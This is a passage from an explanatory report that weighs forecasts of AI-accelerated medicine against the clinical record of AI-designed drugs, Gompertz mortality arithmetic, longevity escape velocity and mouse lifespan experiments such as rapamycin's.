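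A smaller trial is cheaper and recruits its patients sooner, but each patient still has to be followed for the year. It is also more likely to miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one person in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that it will injure none of the 200 people who take it in a trial. Doctors may accept that risk for a dying patient, but they would be less willing to accept it for healthy people who might take a drug against ageing for decades.

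Amodei's example of a fast trial is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators cleared in about nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough. The trials finished quickly partly because the vaccines worked very well. They also finished quickly because the virus was spreading fast and many unvaccinated volunteers caught it within months, an advantage that trials of ageing treatments would not have.

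Governments could shorten the process by cutting paperwork, reviewing results as they arrive and letting stages of testing overlap. AI could prepare the applications, though people would still have to change the rules. The table uses invented figures to show how many years all these changes together might save if AI also made discovery instant.

| Stage | Ordinary drug, now | Ordinary drug, faster | Ageing drug, now | Ageing drug, faster |
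|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Paperwork and review | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Finding participants | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Waiting for the outcome | 3 | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 27 | 21 |

The ordinary drug arrives 2.5 times as fast and the ageing drug only 1.3 times as fast. To speed up the ageing drug further, regulators would have to accept an earlier sign that a drug slows ageing.

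### What would need a superintelligence

Much of this speed-up would not need superintelligence. Many AI workers, each as capable as a good scientist, could read the whole literature, clean up old data, design and analyse experiments, and run thousands of programmes at once. The second-placed team in Arc's contest owed its success largely to patient work of this kind. Expert-level AI might also find overlooked connections between fields, since no biologist has time to read more than a small part of what others publish.

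Amodei's forecast doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion either. He thinks AI will probably help to build better AI, but that this will matter less for science than people imagine, because experiments and other limits will hold research back. He does assume AI better than the best human scientists, which may be necessary for major discoveries to come ten times as fast, as he predicts. If those discoveries depend on an unusual sense of which problems are worth pursuing, a million competent researchers might still lack it. In tests so far, AI has been worst at choosing problems.

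A superintelligence would speed up biology most if it could predict the results of experiments that others have to run. From existing medical records, genetic data and animal studies, for instance, it might correctly predict on its first attempt which drugs would slow ageing in people. That depends partly on whether the existing data contain the answer. If they don't, even a superintelligence would need new experiments and have to wait for the results. Even if they do, it would still have to persuade doctors and regulators to trust a prediction that nobody could fully check for decades.

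## Clinical results of drugs designed with AI

Companies have run human trials of more than a hundred drugs that AI helped find or design. These drugs pass the first phase of trials more often than ordinary drugs. Nobody has shown that they also do better in the second phase, where researchers first learn whether a drug works. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any of them by October 2026.

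### Why most drugs fail in Phase 2

In Phase 1, researchers give a drug to 20 to 100 people to check its safety and find a dose. In Phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to help. In Phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, and about 33% of those pass Phase 2. So of every 100 drugs that enter trials, about 30 stop in Phase 1 and about 47 in Phase 2.

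Phase 2 is the first real test of whether acting on a drug's target helps patients. Biologists choose the target, usually a protein, because experiments in cells and animals suggest that blocking it will help. A safe molecule can block the protein perfectly and still not help patients if the protein wasn't causing their illness. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* attributes 50–60% of Phase 2 failures to drugs that didn't work and another 30% to safety problems.

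### Success rates so far

The most widely cited figures come from a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues, who searched the pipelines of over 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind their percentages. For comparison, BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* quotes industry averages from the data firm PitchBook. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) summarises a newer analysis of small companies over the latest three years by IQVIA, which sells data and trial services to drug companies.

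| Group | Passed Phase 1 | Passed Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered drugs, 2024 study | 21 of 24 (88%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| AI-enabled drugs at small companies, IQVIA | 75% | About the same as similar companies' other drugs |
| Industry average, PitchBook | 40–65% | 29% |

Ten results are far too few to establish the Phase 2 success rate. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. If AI had raised the rate from 29% to 40%, about 140 drugs would have to finish Phase 2 before a standard statistical test could reliably detect the increase. *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI, cites a conference study that counted 117 AI-enabled drugs, of which 60 had completed Phase 1 and 8 had completed Phase 2. The older study counted more Phase 2 completions, ten, presumably because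 each group decides for itself which drugs to include.

The Phase 1 advantage is better supported, but the choice of projects may explain part of it. Andreas Bender led a 2026 review of AI in drug research in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, the review notes that most AI programmes work on well-studied biology and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. IQVIA compared companies of similar size, which makes its comparison fairer but doesn't correct for easier targets.

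A lasting Phase 1 advantage would be useful even if the Phase 2 success rate never improved, because more drugs would pass both phases. Of 100 ordinary drugs, 40 to 65 pass Phase 1, and 29% of those, or 12 to 19, pass Phase 2. If 75 passed Phase 1 and the Phase 2 rate stayed the same, about 22 would pass both. Roland adds that if AI were merely helping weak drugs pass Phase 1, AI-designed drugs should have a lower Phase 2 success rate than other drugs, and they don't.

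Designing drugs with AI has so far made no visible difference to the drug industry as a whole. Overall success rates held steady in 2025, and total development time rose to match its longest in the past decade, partly because trials took longer to enrol patients.

### "Disappointingly limited"

Bender's review calls the evidence of AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026), by one of the review's co-authors, explains the reasoning. The team modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at different stages of drug development and found that higher success rates in trials, especially around Phase 2, would help most. For example, if half of all drugs passed Phase 2 instead of a third, 50% more drugs would reach Phase 3 from the same early research.

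Yet much of the AI work takes place earlier, in the search for molecules that bind to a target, because good data are plentiful there. Chemists know of more than a million such molecules, compared with thousands of marketed drugs. Besides binding to its target, a drug must reach the right tissue, stay there long enough, do little harm and help the patient.

More data won't necessarily close the gap. The review stresses that a laboratory measurement is useful only if it predicts what happens in patients, and many don't. A company could precisely measure a drug's effect on cells in a dish and still learn little about its effect on a human brain. Derek Lowe, who writes about drug discovery, also argues in his commentary on the review that nobody knows how the cell data can be cleaned up and categorised for machine learning, and "honestly, we don't even know if it can be" (quoted in Primack and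 Rychlewski, 2026, *AI is not yet driving drug development*).

Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, reaches a similar conclusion, comparing today's AI-designed molecules to well-made keys that are often for the wrong locks. About a quarter of the drug-target pairs in the industry's 2024 pipeline involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. She proposes measuring much more human biology, which is also her company's business, but the concentration on a few familiar targets is hard to dispute.

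Supporters of AI can reply that drug development takes years and the results will come, but according to the review, many of them had promised to shorten the timelines. A better reply is that the review mostly describes where companies have applied AI, and they could apply it elsewhere. Shaywitz himself allows that AI might find patterns that predict how patients will respond before anyone can explain those patterns. Primack and Rychlewski also mention a Phase 3 cancer trial in which Moderna and Merck use AI to choose targets on each patient's tumour, though this is more relevant to tailoring treatment to individuals than to discovering new drugs.

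### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the leading test of whether AI can find both a new target and a drug for it. Insilico Medicine developed the drug to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs. The company used generative AI to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. One of the lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

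Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, tested the drug in a phase 2a trial, a small early version of phase 2. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to four groups of about 18, which received a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The patients continued their usual medicines. Lung capacity, measured as the most air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo.

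That difference is encouraging, but the groups were very small. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, the 95% confidence interval for the placebo group ran from a loss of 116.1 mL to a gain of 75.6 mL. If results in the top-dose group varied about as much, the margin of error on the 119 mL difference would be roughly 135 mL, so the drug might have had no effect. Taking the best of three dosing schedules also makes a good result more likely to occur by chance.

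The trial's main purpose was to test safety. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* concludes that patients tolerated the drug, with rare problems including liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium. Coughing improved in patients on the highest dose, but other quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive. Xu and colleagues call for longer trials in more varied patients.

Insilico gave the drug to its first Phase 3 patient in September 2026. The trial will compare a year of treatment with a year of placebo in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. If half of them receive the drug and individual results vary as much as they did in the first trial, the margin of error will shrink to about 45 mL, small enough to confirm or rule out a benefit as large as the one estimated in that trial. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry.

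### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib is much closer to approval, and its results are much clearer. It is a pill that blocks a protein called TYK2 to treat psoriasis, a disease that causes scaly patches of skin. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the drug company Takeda ran two Phase 3 trials. After 16 weeks, 69–71% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11–13% on placebo. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* reports that it also beat an approved rival in a direct comparison. The FDA expects to decide whether to approve it in the first quarter of 2027.

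The drug may not count as AI-designed, however. Nimbus and the software company Schrödinger started around 2016 with physics-based simulation, which uses the forces between atoms to calculate how tightly a molecule should bind to a protein. Nimbus combined this with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Biologists had already established that the protein TYK2 was a good target. Peter Tummino, who heads Nimbus's research, said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". Companies usually have a commercial reason to claim the AI label, so his reluctance is some evidence that it doesn't fit.

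Approval would be good news for patients and for computational chemistry. It would provide little evidence about whether AI can discover what causes a disease, because people had already identified the cause in this case.

### VRG50635 and other failures

Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635 as a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists the drug among the field's high-profile setbacks because it never got beyond an early-stage trial. IntuitionLabs reports that it missed the trial's main goal for effectiveness. Verge had hoped that levels of neurofilament light chain, a protein released by damaged nerve cells, would fall, but they rose. The company has since shifted from developing its own drugs towards partnerships built around its AI platform.

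This result suggests that the drug did not protect nerve cells, although it doesn't show whether the target was wrong or the drug acted on it too weakly. Success rates by phase can miss failures like this one. Verge looked for signs of effectiveness in a phase 1b trial, so a count of phase 2 failures would leave it out.

AI-designed drugs have failed for other reasons too. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment was safe in a trial of 91 adults but missed its goals for itch and inflammation. Schrödinger stopped work on a cancer drug after two patients died from the treatment in Phase 1. Recursion abandoned a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain even though lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose, compared with 28% on placebo. Drugs designed without AI fail in the same ways, so these cases mainly show that AI-designed drugs still face the usual risks.

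### Time and money saved before trials

The clearest gains come before clinical trials. Insilico Medicine says in *AI Meets IPF* that it takes an average of 13 months from starting a project to choosing a molecule for development, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for the industry. Delphi Digital's *The AI-designed drug pipeline* gives 12 to 18 months for more than 20 of Insilico's programmes, but compares this with an average of 4.5 years. The saving is about 1 to 3.5 years, depending on the figures used.

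Companies reported these figures themselves and decided when each project officially began, and nobody has run the same project with and without AI. But several companies have reported similar speeds, so AI probably does save time. The saving is between a fifteenth and a third of the 10 to 15 years that drug development usually takes.

Fast exploratory research doesn't guarantee a useful drug. Exscientia and its Japanese partner finished this stage in less than 12 months for DSP-1181, often called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. They abandoned the drug two years after the trials began.

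The financial saving is harder to establish. Insilico says its projects cost a fraction of the usual amount, which it puts at more than $430 million for work before trials. Industry averages of this kind usually include spending on projects that failed, so comparing them with the cost of one successful project exaggerates the saving. The largest costs come later, in Phase 2 and 3 trials.

### Old tools in new trials

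Drugs now in late trials were designed with tools that are several years old. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020. Rentosertib existed by February 2023, when the FDA gave it a special status for treatments of rare diseases, within three months of ChatGPT's release. Its Phase 3 results should arrive six years and eight months after the FDA's decision. At the same pace, a molecule that a company finished designing in December 2026 would have Phase 3 results in the second half of 2033.

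The best-funded companies face this delay too. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis runs in addition to Google DeepMind, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not tested a drug in people by the middle of the year. Hassabis had hoped to start trials by the end of 2025, then moved the target to the end of 2026.

The weak Phase 2 record is therefore poor evidence about what the models of 2026 can do. An AI that can prove theorems no mathematician could prove might also choose drug targets better than the specialised programs of 2020. But according to the review, the drugs failed because the available data often don't predict what happens in patients, and that problem doesn't depend on the age of the software.

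Because of the delay, no clinical evidence yet supports Amodei's compressed century, let alone much longer lives. If rentosertib and zasocitinib both succeed, they will help people with two diseases, and will have taken about as long to develop as most drugs do.

Researchers could get an earlier indication by asking current models to predict the results of Phase 2 trials already under way, whether or not AI designed the drugs, and recording the predictions before the companies announce the results. If a model consistently picked out the drugs that work, this would show within a year or two that AI had begun to overcome the main cause of failure.

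## What death rates imply about living much longer

Drugs designed with AI have not been in trials long enough to show whether they lengthen lives. Death rates offer another way to judge the prediction that people will live much longer, because they show how much any treatment would have to change the risk of death. The size of that change depends on whether the treatment lowers the risk by the same proportion at every age or slows its rise as people get older.

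### The Gompertz law

In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz observed that an adult's risk of death grows by roughly the same percentage with each year of age. His law is:

m(t) = α × e^(βt)

Here m is the death rate at age t, α sets the level of the curve, and β sets how steeply it rises. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits the formula to American men in 2010–2019, with α at 0.000058 and β at 0.085. On this curve the death rate rises about 8.9% per year of age and doubles every 8.2 years. The rate is 0.17% a year at age 40, 0.95% at 60 and 5.2% at 80.

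The formula works best from about 40 onwards, and it leaves out infant deaths and many of the accidents in early adulthood. After 80, recorded death rates rise more slowly than it predicts, though *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* attributes at least some of this to faulty records. Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher (2020), in *Demographic Perspectives on the Rise of Longevity*, cite Italian data in which the yearly risk of death levels off at about 50% after 105. Even if it does level off, the average length of life hardly changes, because at that risk only about one 105-year-old in a thousand reaches 115.

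### Lower death rates and slower ageing

Halving the death rate at every age gives each person the risk of someone 8.2 years younger, so it adds only about eight years of life. Halving it again adds another eight. To add 70 years this way, medicine would have to cut death rates about 380-fold. A man of 110 would then be no more likely to die within the year than a man of 40 is today.

Slowing ageing achieves much more. Vaupel and his co-authors imagine a breakthrough after which people take two years to deteriorate as much as they now do in one. This halves β in the formula, so the death rate doubles every 16 years instead of every eight. The table shows how each change would affect the American curve, assuming the Gompertz law holds at all ages.

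| Change | Average length of life |
|---|---|
| None | 79 |
| Death rates halved at every age | 87 |
| Death rates cut by nine-tenths at every age | 106 |
| Death rates cut 380-fold at every age | 149 |
| Ageing at half speed from birth | 142 |

The benefit of ageing at half the speed would build up over time. A person of 80 would have the risk of death of a 40-year-old today, and a person of 140 that of a 70-year-old. Life expectancy would not quite double, because people would spend twice as long at each level of risk.

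People already alive would gain less. A man of 50 can now expect to reach about 81. If he aged at half speed from then on, he could expect to reach about 98, a gain of 17 years instead of 63. If his ageing stopped at 50, his risk of dying would stay at 0.4% a year and he could expect to live almost 250 more years. To reach the much longer lifespans that Bostrom discusses, he would need some of his earlier ageing reversed.

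Some evidence indicates that the slope of the curve is hard to change. Christensen (2023), in *Biodemography of Aging, Celebrating James W. Vaupel, PhD*, summarises comparisons of several populations of non-human primates, which suggest that life expectancy can keep improving but that the rate of ageing probably can't be slowed. But none of those animals took a drug designed to slow ageing. The comparisons show that better living conditions change the slope little, which is weaker evidence about what medicine might do.

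### If cancer or heart disease disappeared

Heart disease and cancer each cause roughly a fifth of American deaths. If either disappeared and other risks stayed the same, death rates would fall by about a fifth. On the Gompertz curve, that would add two and a half to three years to the average life. The true figure for cancer is probably a little higher, because cancer tends to kill people younger. Curing both would add about six years.

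These gains are small for such large achievements because a person saved from cancer at 75 still faces stroke, dementia and infections, and the risk of dying from all causes other than cancer also keeps doubling with age. Even if medicine removed nine-tenths of the risk of death at every age, the average lifespan would reach only 106 years.

Amodei thinks AI could reduce cancer deaths by 95% or more, and expects most other diseases to be easier to treat. If he is right, people would live longer and in much better health. But they would not approach the age of 150 unless some treatment also slowed ageing, or the cures together cut deaths by far more than anyone expects for cancer alone.

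### Deriving longevity escape velocity

Life-extension advocates use "escape velocity", a term Aubrey de Grey introduced in *Escape Velocity* (2004), for progress that lowers people's risk of death faster than ageing raises it. The Gompertz law, which describes how death rates rise with age, shows how fast that progress must be.

Suppose medical progress lowers the death rate at every age by a steady proportion, ρ, each year. A person who survives n years has become n years older, which raises the risk, but also benefits from n years of progress, which lowers it. If the starting risk is m₀, the risk after n years is:

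m = m₀ × e^((β − ρ)n)

A person's risk of death stops rising with age when ρ equals β. If β is 0.085, death rates at each age must fall by about 8.15% a year to cancel the 8.9% rise from getting a year older (1.089 × 0.9185 = 1). Remaining life expectancy then stops shrinking too, because on this curve it depends only on the current risk.

| Yearly fall in death rates | Average further life of a man of 60 |
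|---|---|
| None | 23 years |
| 2% | 27 years |
| 5% | 37 years |
| 7% | 57 years |
| 8.15% | 105 years |

Most of the benefit comes near the threshold, so a world at half of escape velocity would look fairly ordinary. Medicine would also have to keep up the pace, and fifty years of 8.15% annual declines would cut death rates 70-fold. If treatments halved the speed of ageing, death rates would then need to fall by only about 4% a year to keep a person's risk of dying from rising.

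No long-lived country has sustained a fall in the risk of dying close to 8% a year. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, examined 450 regions in 13 Western European countries from 1992 to 2019. In the three age groups they report, between 35 and 84, the risk of dying fell by 0.7% to 2.4% a year, depending on sex, age and decade. Reaching escape velocity would therefore require progress between three and twelve times as fast. Vaupel and colleagues report that the yearly risk of death for 85-year-old Swedish women fell from about 17% in 1950 to 7% in 2018, or 1.3% a year. At escape velocity, the same improvement would have taken about ten years instead of 68.

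### Months returned for each year lived

Death rates for European men over 55 fell by 1.2% to 1.4% a year in the 2010s, which adds about a month and a half each year to the remaining life of a man of 60. Enthusiasts for life extension often say that progress already adds four or five months for every year a person lives, which would put the world more than a third of the way to escape velocity. For a man of 60 to gain that much, death rates would have to fall by about 3.5% to 4.4% a year.

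Two mistakes can produce the higher figure. One is to count the benefit of having survived. A man of 60 can expect 22.7 more years, and at 61 he can expect 21.9 even if medicine doesn't improve, because he is no longer at risk of dying at 60. A year has passed, but his remaining life expectancy has fallen by about two and a half months less than a year. Adding the month and a half from medicine gives four months.

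The other mistake is to treat gains in life expectancy from one birth year to the next as gains for one person as they age. La Follette School of Public Affairs' *New research reveals longevity gains slowing, life expectancy of 100 unlikely* reports that, in rich countries, life expectancy rose by about five and a half months with each successive year of birth from 1900 to 1938. Much of that gain came from fewer deaths in childhood, which can't benefit someone who is already 60.

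### Slower gains since 1990

In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues concluded in *Nature Aging* that radical life extension this century is implausible. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the highest life expectancy. Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed* (2024) reports that life expectancy in Hong Kong and those eight countries rose by an average of 6.5 years over the period, but more slowly in the last decade than in the 1990s. In most of them, the annual gain fell below 0.2 years.

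Olshansky's team also estimated what share of children born in 2019 will reach 100. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports the estimates as 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys in Hong Kong, and 3.1% of girls and 1.3% of boys in the United States.

Life extension can count as "radical" and still fall far short of super-longevity. The Medical Republic's *Life expectancy won’t keep going up the way it has* gives the definition as a gain in life expectancy of 0.3 years per year. Only South Korea and Hong Kong achieved this, and Hong Kong stopped in 2000. On the Gompertz curve, that pace requires death rates to fall by about 2.5% a year. At that pace, a country with a life expectancy of 84 would take 220 years to reach 150. If even this pace is implausible with existing methods, super-longevity is even less plausible with them.

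TIME reports Olshansky's view that clean water, vaccines, drugs and surgery are approaching their greatest possible effect, and that much longer lives would require new ways to alter the biology of ageing. He doesn't rule out such methods. People who expect AI to bring super-longevity mostly agree with him that new methods are needed, but disagree about how soon anyone will find them.

### Replies and newer studies

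Dmitri Jdanov and Domantas Jasilionis, of the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, replied to Olshansky in the same journal. In *Optimistic versus pessimistic scenarios for future life expectancy*, they accept that further progress will be difficult but argue that demographers should also consider regions and groups whose life expectancy is above their country's average.

Bonnet and colleagues studied life expectancy in 450 regions of Western Europe. Across all the regions, yearly gains fell from about 100 days in the 1990s to 55 in 2018–2019 for men, and from about 72 days to 35 for women. But gains slowed much less in the tenth of regions where people live longest, which Bonnet and colleagues take as a sign that human life expectancy has not reached its limit. They link the general slowdown mainly to deaths between ages 55 and 74. Some of its likely causes, such as smoking among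 women in western Germany, are unrelated to any biological limit.

The leading regions are weaker evidence for optimism than they first appear. In the top tenth of regions, women's annual gains in life expectancy fell from 66 days in the 2000s to 44 in the 2010s. The regions in that tenth also change every year. For men, the western part of inner London rose from 132nd place in 2005 to first in 2019, possibly in part because richer and healthier people moved there. Gains have slowed in the regions that led in the 1990s. Even in the best regions, life expectancy rises by only about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women.

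Period life expectancy, the usual measure, is how long people would live on average if one year's death rates applied throughout their lives. Cohort life expectancy is the average for people actually born in a given year, so it includes improvements in death rates that arrive as they age. Researchers have to forecast part of it when some of those people are still alive. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) uses six forecasting methods to estimate cohort life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries.

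For people born from 1900 to 1938, cohort life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth. At that rate, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. But the six forecasting methods give gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per year of birth, and none predicts an average lifespan of 100 for any group born by 2000.

The methods might underestimate lifespans, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of them on people born from 1919 to 1938, whose actual lifespans they could check. Some of the forecasts were too low. Excluding one less precise method, the errors for the leading countries were 13% to 79% of the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend. These errors could therefore explain some of the slowdown, and most of it for the least accurate method.

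Childhood deaths provide firmer evidence. In Switzerland, 54% of the slowdown comes from smaller gains before the age of five, and 70% from smaller gains before 20. Everyone in the study has already passed those ages, so no future treatment can change that part of the result. When Andrade and colleagues doubled the forecast pace of improvement at later ages, the average Swiss gain rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years, still well below the earlier 0.52. Escape velocity would require much more than a doubling, though. The study is a good guide to what continued ordinary progress would bring, but it doesn't test a treatment that slows ageing.

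### The record of broken limits

Experts have often announced a limit to life expectancy and been wrong. In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel compared such predictions with the highest female life expectancy in any country. Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* reports that life expectancy passed the predicted limits an average of five years after publication. In 1928 Louis Dublin set a limit below 65, which women in New Zealand had already passed. Olshansky and his colleagues set a limit of 85 in 1990, and Japanese women reached it in 2002, according to N-IUSSP's *Progression de l’espérance de vie*.

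Oeppen and Vaupel found that the highest national life expectancy had risen by three months a year for 160 years, although the leading country changed over time. Vaupel and colleagues later extended the series, which now runs from 46 years for Swedish women in 1840 to 87 for Japanese women in 2016. Critics dispute how steady the rise has been. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* argues that the pace has varied with the causes of progress, and that life expectancy rose more slowly when medicine was reducing heart disease than when it was defeating infections.

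This history is a strong reason to distrust any claim that life expectancy can't rise above about 90. It also shows that medicine can lower the risk of death in old age. In 2016 a French woman of 70 had the same risk of death as a woman of 59 half a century earlier. *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts* finds that most past gains came from more people surviving to a fairly fixed old age, but that this age is rising among people born between 1910 and 1950.

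However, the forecasts were wrong by years, which is far less than a lifetime. Even if record life expectancy kept rising by three months a year, it would take about 250 years to rise from 87 to 150. Vaupel and colleagues also see little change so far in death rates after 100, and warn that life expectancy will not reach 100 unless someone can reduce those rates.

### Whether 150 is "on trend"

Amodei argues that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75, so doubling again to 150 in a "compressed 21st century" would be "on trend". According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he said at Davos in January 2025 that if biologists would take a century to double the average lifespan, AI might do it in five to ten years. This argument depends on whether biologists would double it in a century.

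His starting figure is low for the richest countries. Wilmoth, in *In Search of Limits*, puts their average life expectancy at about 50 years in 1900, and *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* gives 49.2 for the United States, rising 58% to 77.9 by 2007. But *A set of indicators for decomposing the secular increase of life expectancy* reports that life expectancy almost doubled in developed countries, so the size of the increase depends on the countries included.

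The source of the increase in life expectancy matters more. Suppose a third of all babies die in infancy and everyone else lives to 65. Life expectancy is about 43. If medicine then saves every baby, it rises to 65, although no adult lives any longer. Nobody can repeat that gain, because no infant deaths remain to prevent. Rich countries have nearly reached this point. On the American curve, preventing every death before 50 would add only about two years, and a few more years once infant deaths and accidents among the young are included.

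Amodei accepts that slowing ageing will take different methods from those that prevented mostly childhood deaths, but he replies that any smooth trend in something complex combines very different causes. He is partly right, since record life expectancy kept rising after 1950, when the main gains shifted from the young to the old.

But the trend Amodei appeals to adds about the same number of years each century rather than doubling life expectancy. Record life expectancy took 176 years to rise from 46 to 87, or about three months a year. At that rate, another century of progress would add 25 years and bring the record to 112. So even if AI compressed that century of progress into a decade, and the trend held, life expectancy would fall far short of 150. Amodei's forecast needs a treatment that roughly halves the speed of ageing, which isn't part of the trend. His better arguments are that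 some drugs already lengthen the lives of rats and that some turtles live for 200 years.

### What a new treatment would change

Death rates show how large a change super-longevity requires, but not whether biologists can find a treatment to produce it. Bonnet and colleagues point out that many people in the 1960s thought progress was nearly over, because doctors in rich countries could already control most infectious diseases. Deaths from heart disease then fell for decades, thanks to drugs and habits that no one could have predicted from the earlier death rates.

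The effect of a treatment that slowed ageing would also take years to appear in death rates. If every 50-year-old began ageing at half speed tomorrow, their death rate a year later would be only 4% lower than without the treatment, a difference that is hard to distinguish from the effect of a mild flu season. It would be 35% lower after ten years and 57% lower after twenty. Experiments on ageing could reveal such a treatment much earlier.

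## Experiments that aim to slow or reverse ageing

A laboratory mouse lives a little over two years, so researchers can learn fairly quickly whether a drug lengthens its life. Such experiments provide the best evidence that medicine can change the pace of ageing. In the better ones, drugs have extended mouse lifespans by up to about a third. Nobody has yet shown that any drug slows ageing in people, and a treatment meant to make old human cells young again reached its first patient only in June 2026.

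### Drugs that lengthen the lives of mice

Many reports of long-lived mice are unreliable because the researchers used a single inbred strain or a control group that died unusually young. The US National Institute on Aging therefore supports the Interventions Testing Program (ITP), which tests drugs to a common standard. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) describes the programme's methods. Laboratories in Maine, Michigan and Texas run each test in parallel, so a result that depends on conditions in one laboratory will not repeat in the others. The mice are genetically varied, as people are. Each test includes both sexes and enough animals for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan, even if one laboratory produces no data. The programme also publishes its failures, and only about 15% of the drugs it accepts lengthen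 life at the first dose tested.

Fourteen drugs or combinations have lengthened life in mice of at least one sex. Rapamycin has the largest effect of any single drug. It raised median lifespan, the age by which half the mice had died, by 23% in males and 26% in females. Rapamycin blocks mTOR, a protein that drives cell growth when food is plentiful, and doctors use it to prevent organ rejection in transplant patients. In *Lifespan benefits for the combination of rapamycin plus acarbose and for captopril*, Strong, Miller and colleagues (2022) combined it with acarbose, a diabetes drug that slows the digestion of starch. Males on both drugs lived 29% longer, the programme's best result. Adding metformin, another diabetes drug, to rapamycin gave no significant extra benefit.

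Other groups report larger increases in lifespan. *Bench to bedside* (Lamming, 2026) lists a combination of rapamycin and the cancer drug trametinib that raised median lifespan by 27% in male mice and 35% in females. The largest gain it lists for rapamycin alone in ordinary mice is 43%, but the untreated males in that experiment lived a median of only 509 days. The treated males therefore lived a median of about 728 days, less than the 807 days that untreated males lived in one ITP test.

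About 80% of the ITP's mice die of cancer, so a drug could lengthen their lives just by preventing tumours. To check whether rapamycin does only that, researchers examined treated mice at 22 months, when most were still alive. Nine of ten age-related changes in their tissues were less common than in untreated mice, and the difference was statistically significant for five, in organs that included the heart, liver and tendons. This is good evidence that rapamycin does more than prevent cancer.

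Nine of the fourteen treatments work only in males, and biologists mostly don't know why. The diabetes drug canagliflozin lengthened males' lives but shortened the lives of females who started it at 16 months. Old females had about three times as much of the drug in their blood as old males, so the dose may have poisoned them.

A treatment's value to people now alive depends heavily on whether it still works when started in middle age. Austad and his co-authors say that mice get essentially the full benefit of rapamycin when treatment starts in midlife. Lamming's figures from ITP tests support this for a low dose but not for a high one.

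| Rapamycin in food | Age at start | Gain, males | Gain, females |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 parts per million | 9 months | 10–13% | 18–21% |
| 14 parts per million | 20 months | 9% | 13% |
| 42 parts per million | 9 months | 23% | 26% |
| 42 parts per million | 20 months | 11% | 15% |

At the high dose, mice that started at 20 months gained only about half as much, although the comparison is between separate experiments. A drug that adds 11% to 15% to lifespan when started about 70% of the way through a normal life would still be remarkable in people.

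If the best results carried over in full to people, a gain of 26% would raise American life expectancy from about 79 to about 100, and a gain of 35% would raise it to about 107, still far short of 150. Some mutations extend the lives of mice more than any ITP drug. Ames dwarf mice, which have too little growth hormone, live over 40% longer than normal. But giving them growth hormone for six weeks early in life removes this advantage, which suggests that part of the benefit depends on a stage of development that adult patients have already passed.

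### Amodei's claim about rats

The well-replicated experiments don't support Amodei's claim that drugs already raise maximum lifespan in rats by 25–50% "with limited ill effects", which he uses to support his forecast of a doubled human lifespan. Those experiments used mice, and their gains of 25% or more are in median lifespan, which can rise without any change in the maximum. Rapamycin raised maximum lifespan by 9% in males and 14% in females in its first ITP test, according to *Nutrient-Response Pathways in Healthspan and Lifespan Regulation*. *Longevity, aging and rapamycin* describes it as the first drug to extend maximum lifespan in any mammal.

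There is much less evidence from rats. *The goal of geroscience is life extension* reports that resveratrol, a compound found in red wine, did not lengthen their lives. Rats do live longer when they are fed about 30% less than they would choose to eat, but that is a diet rather than a drug.

### Why gains shrink in longer-lived animals

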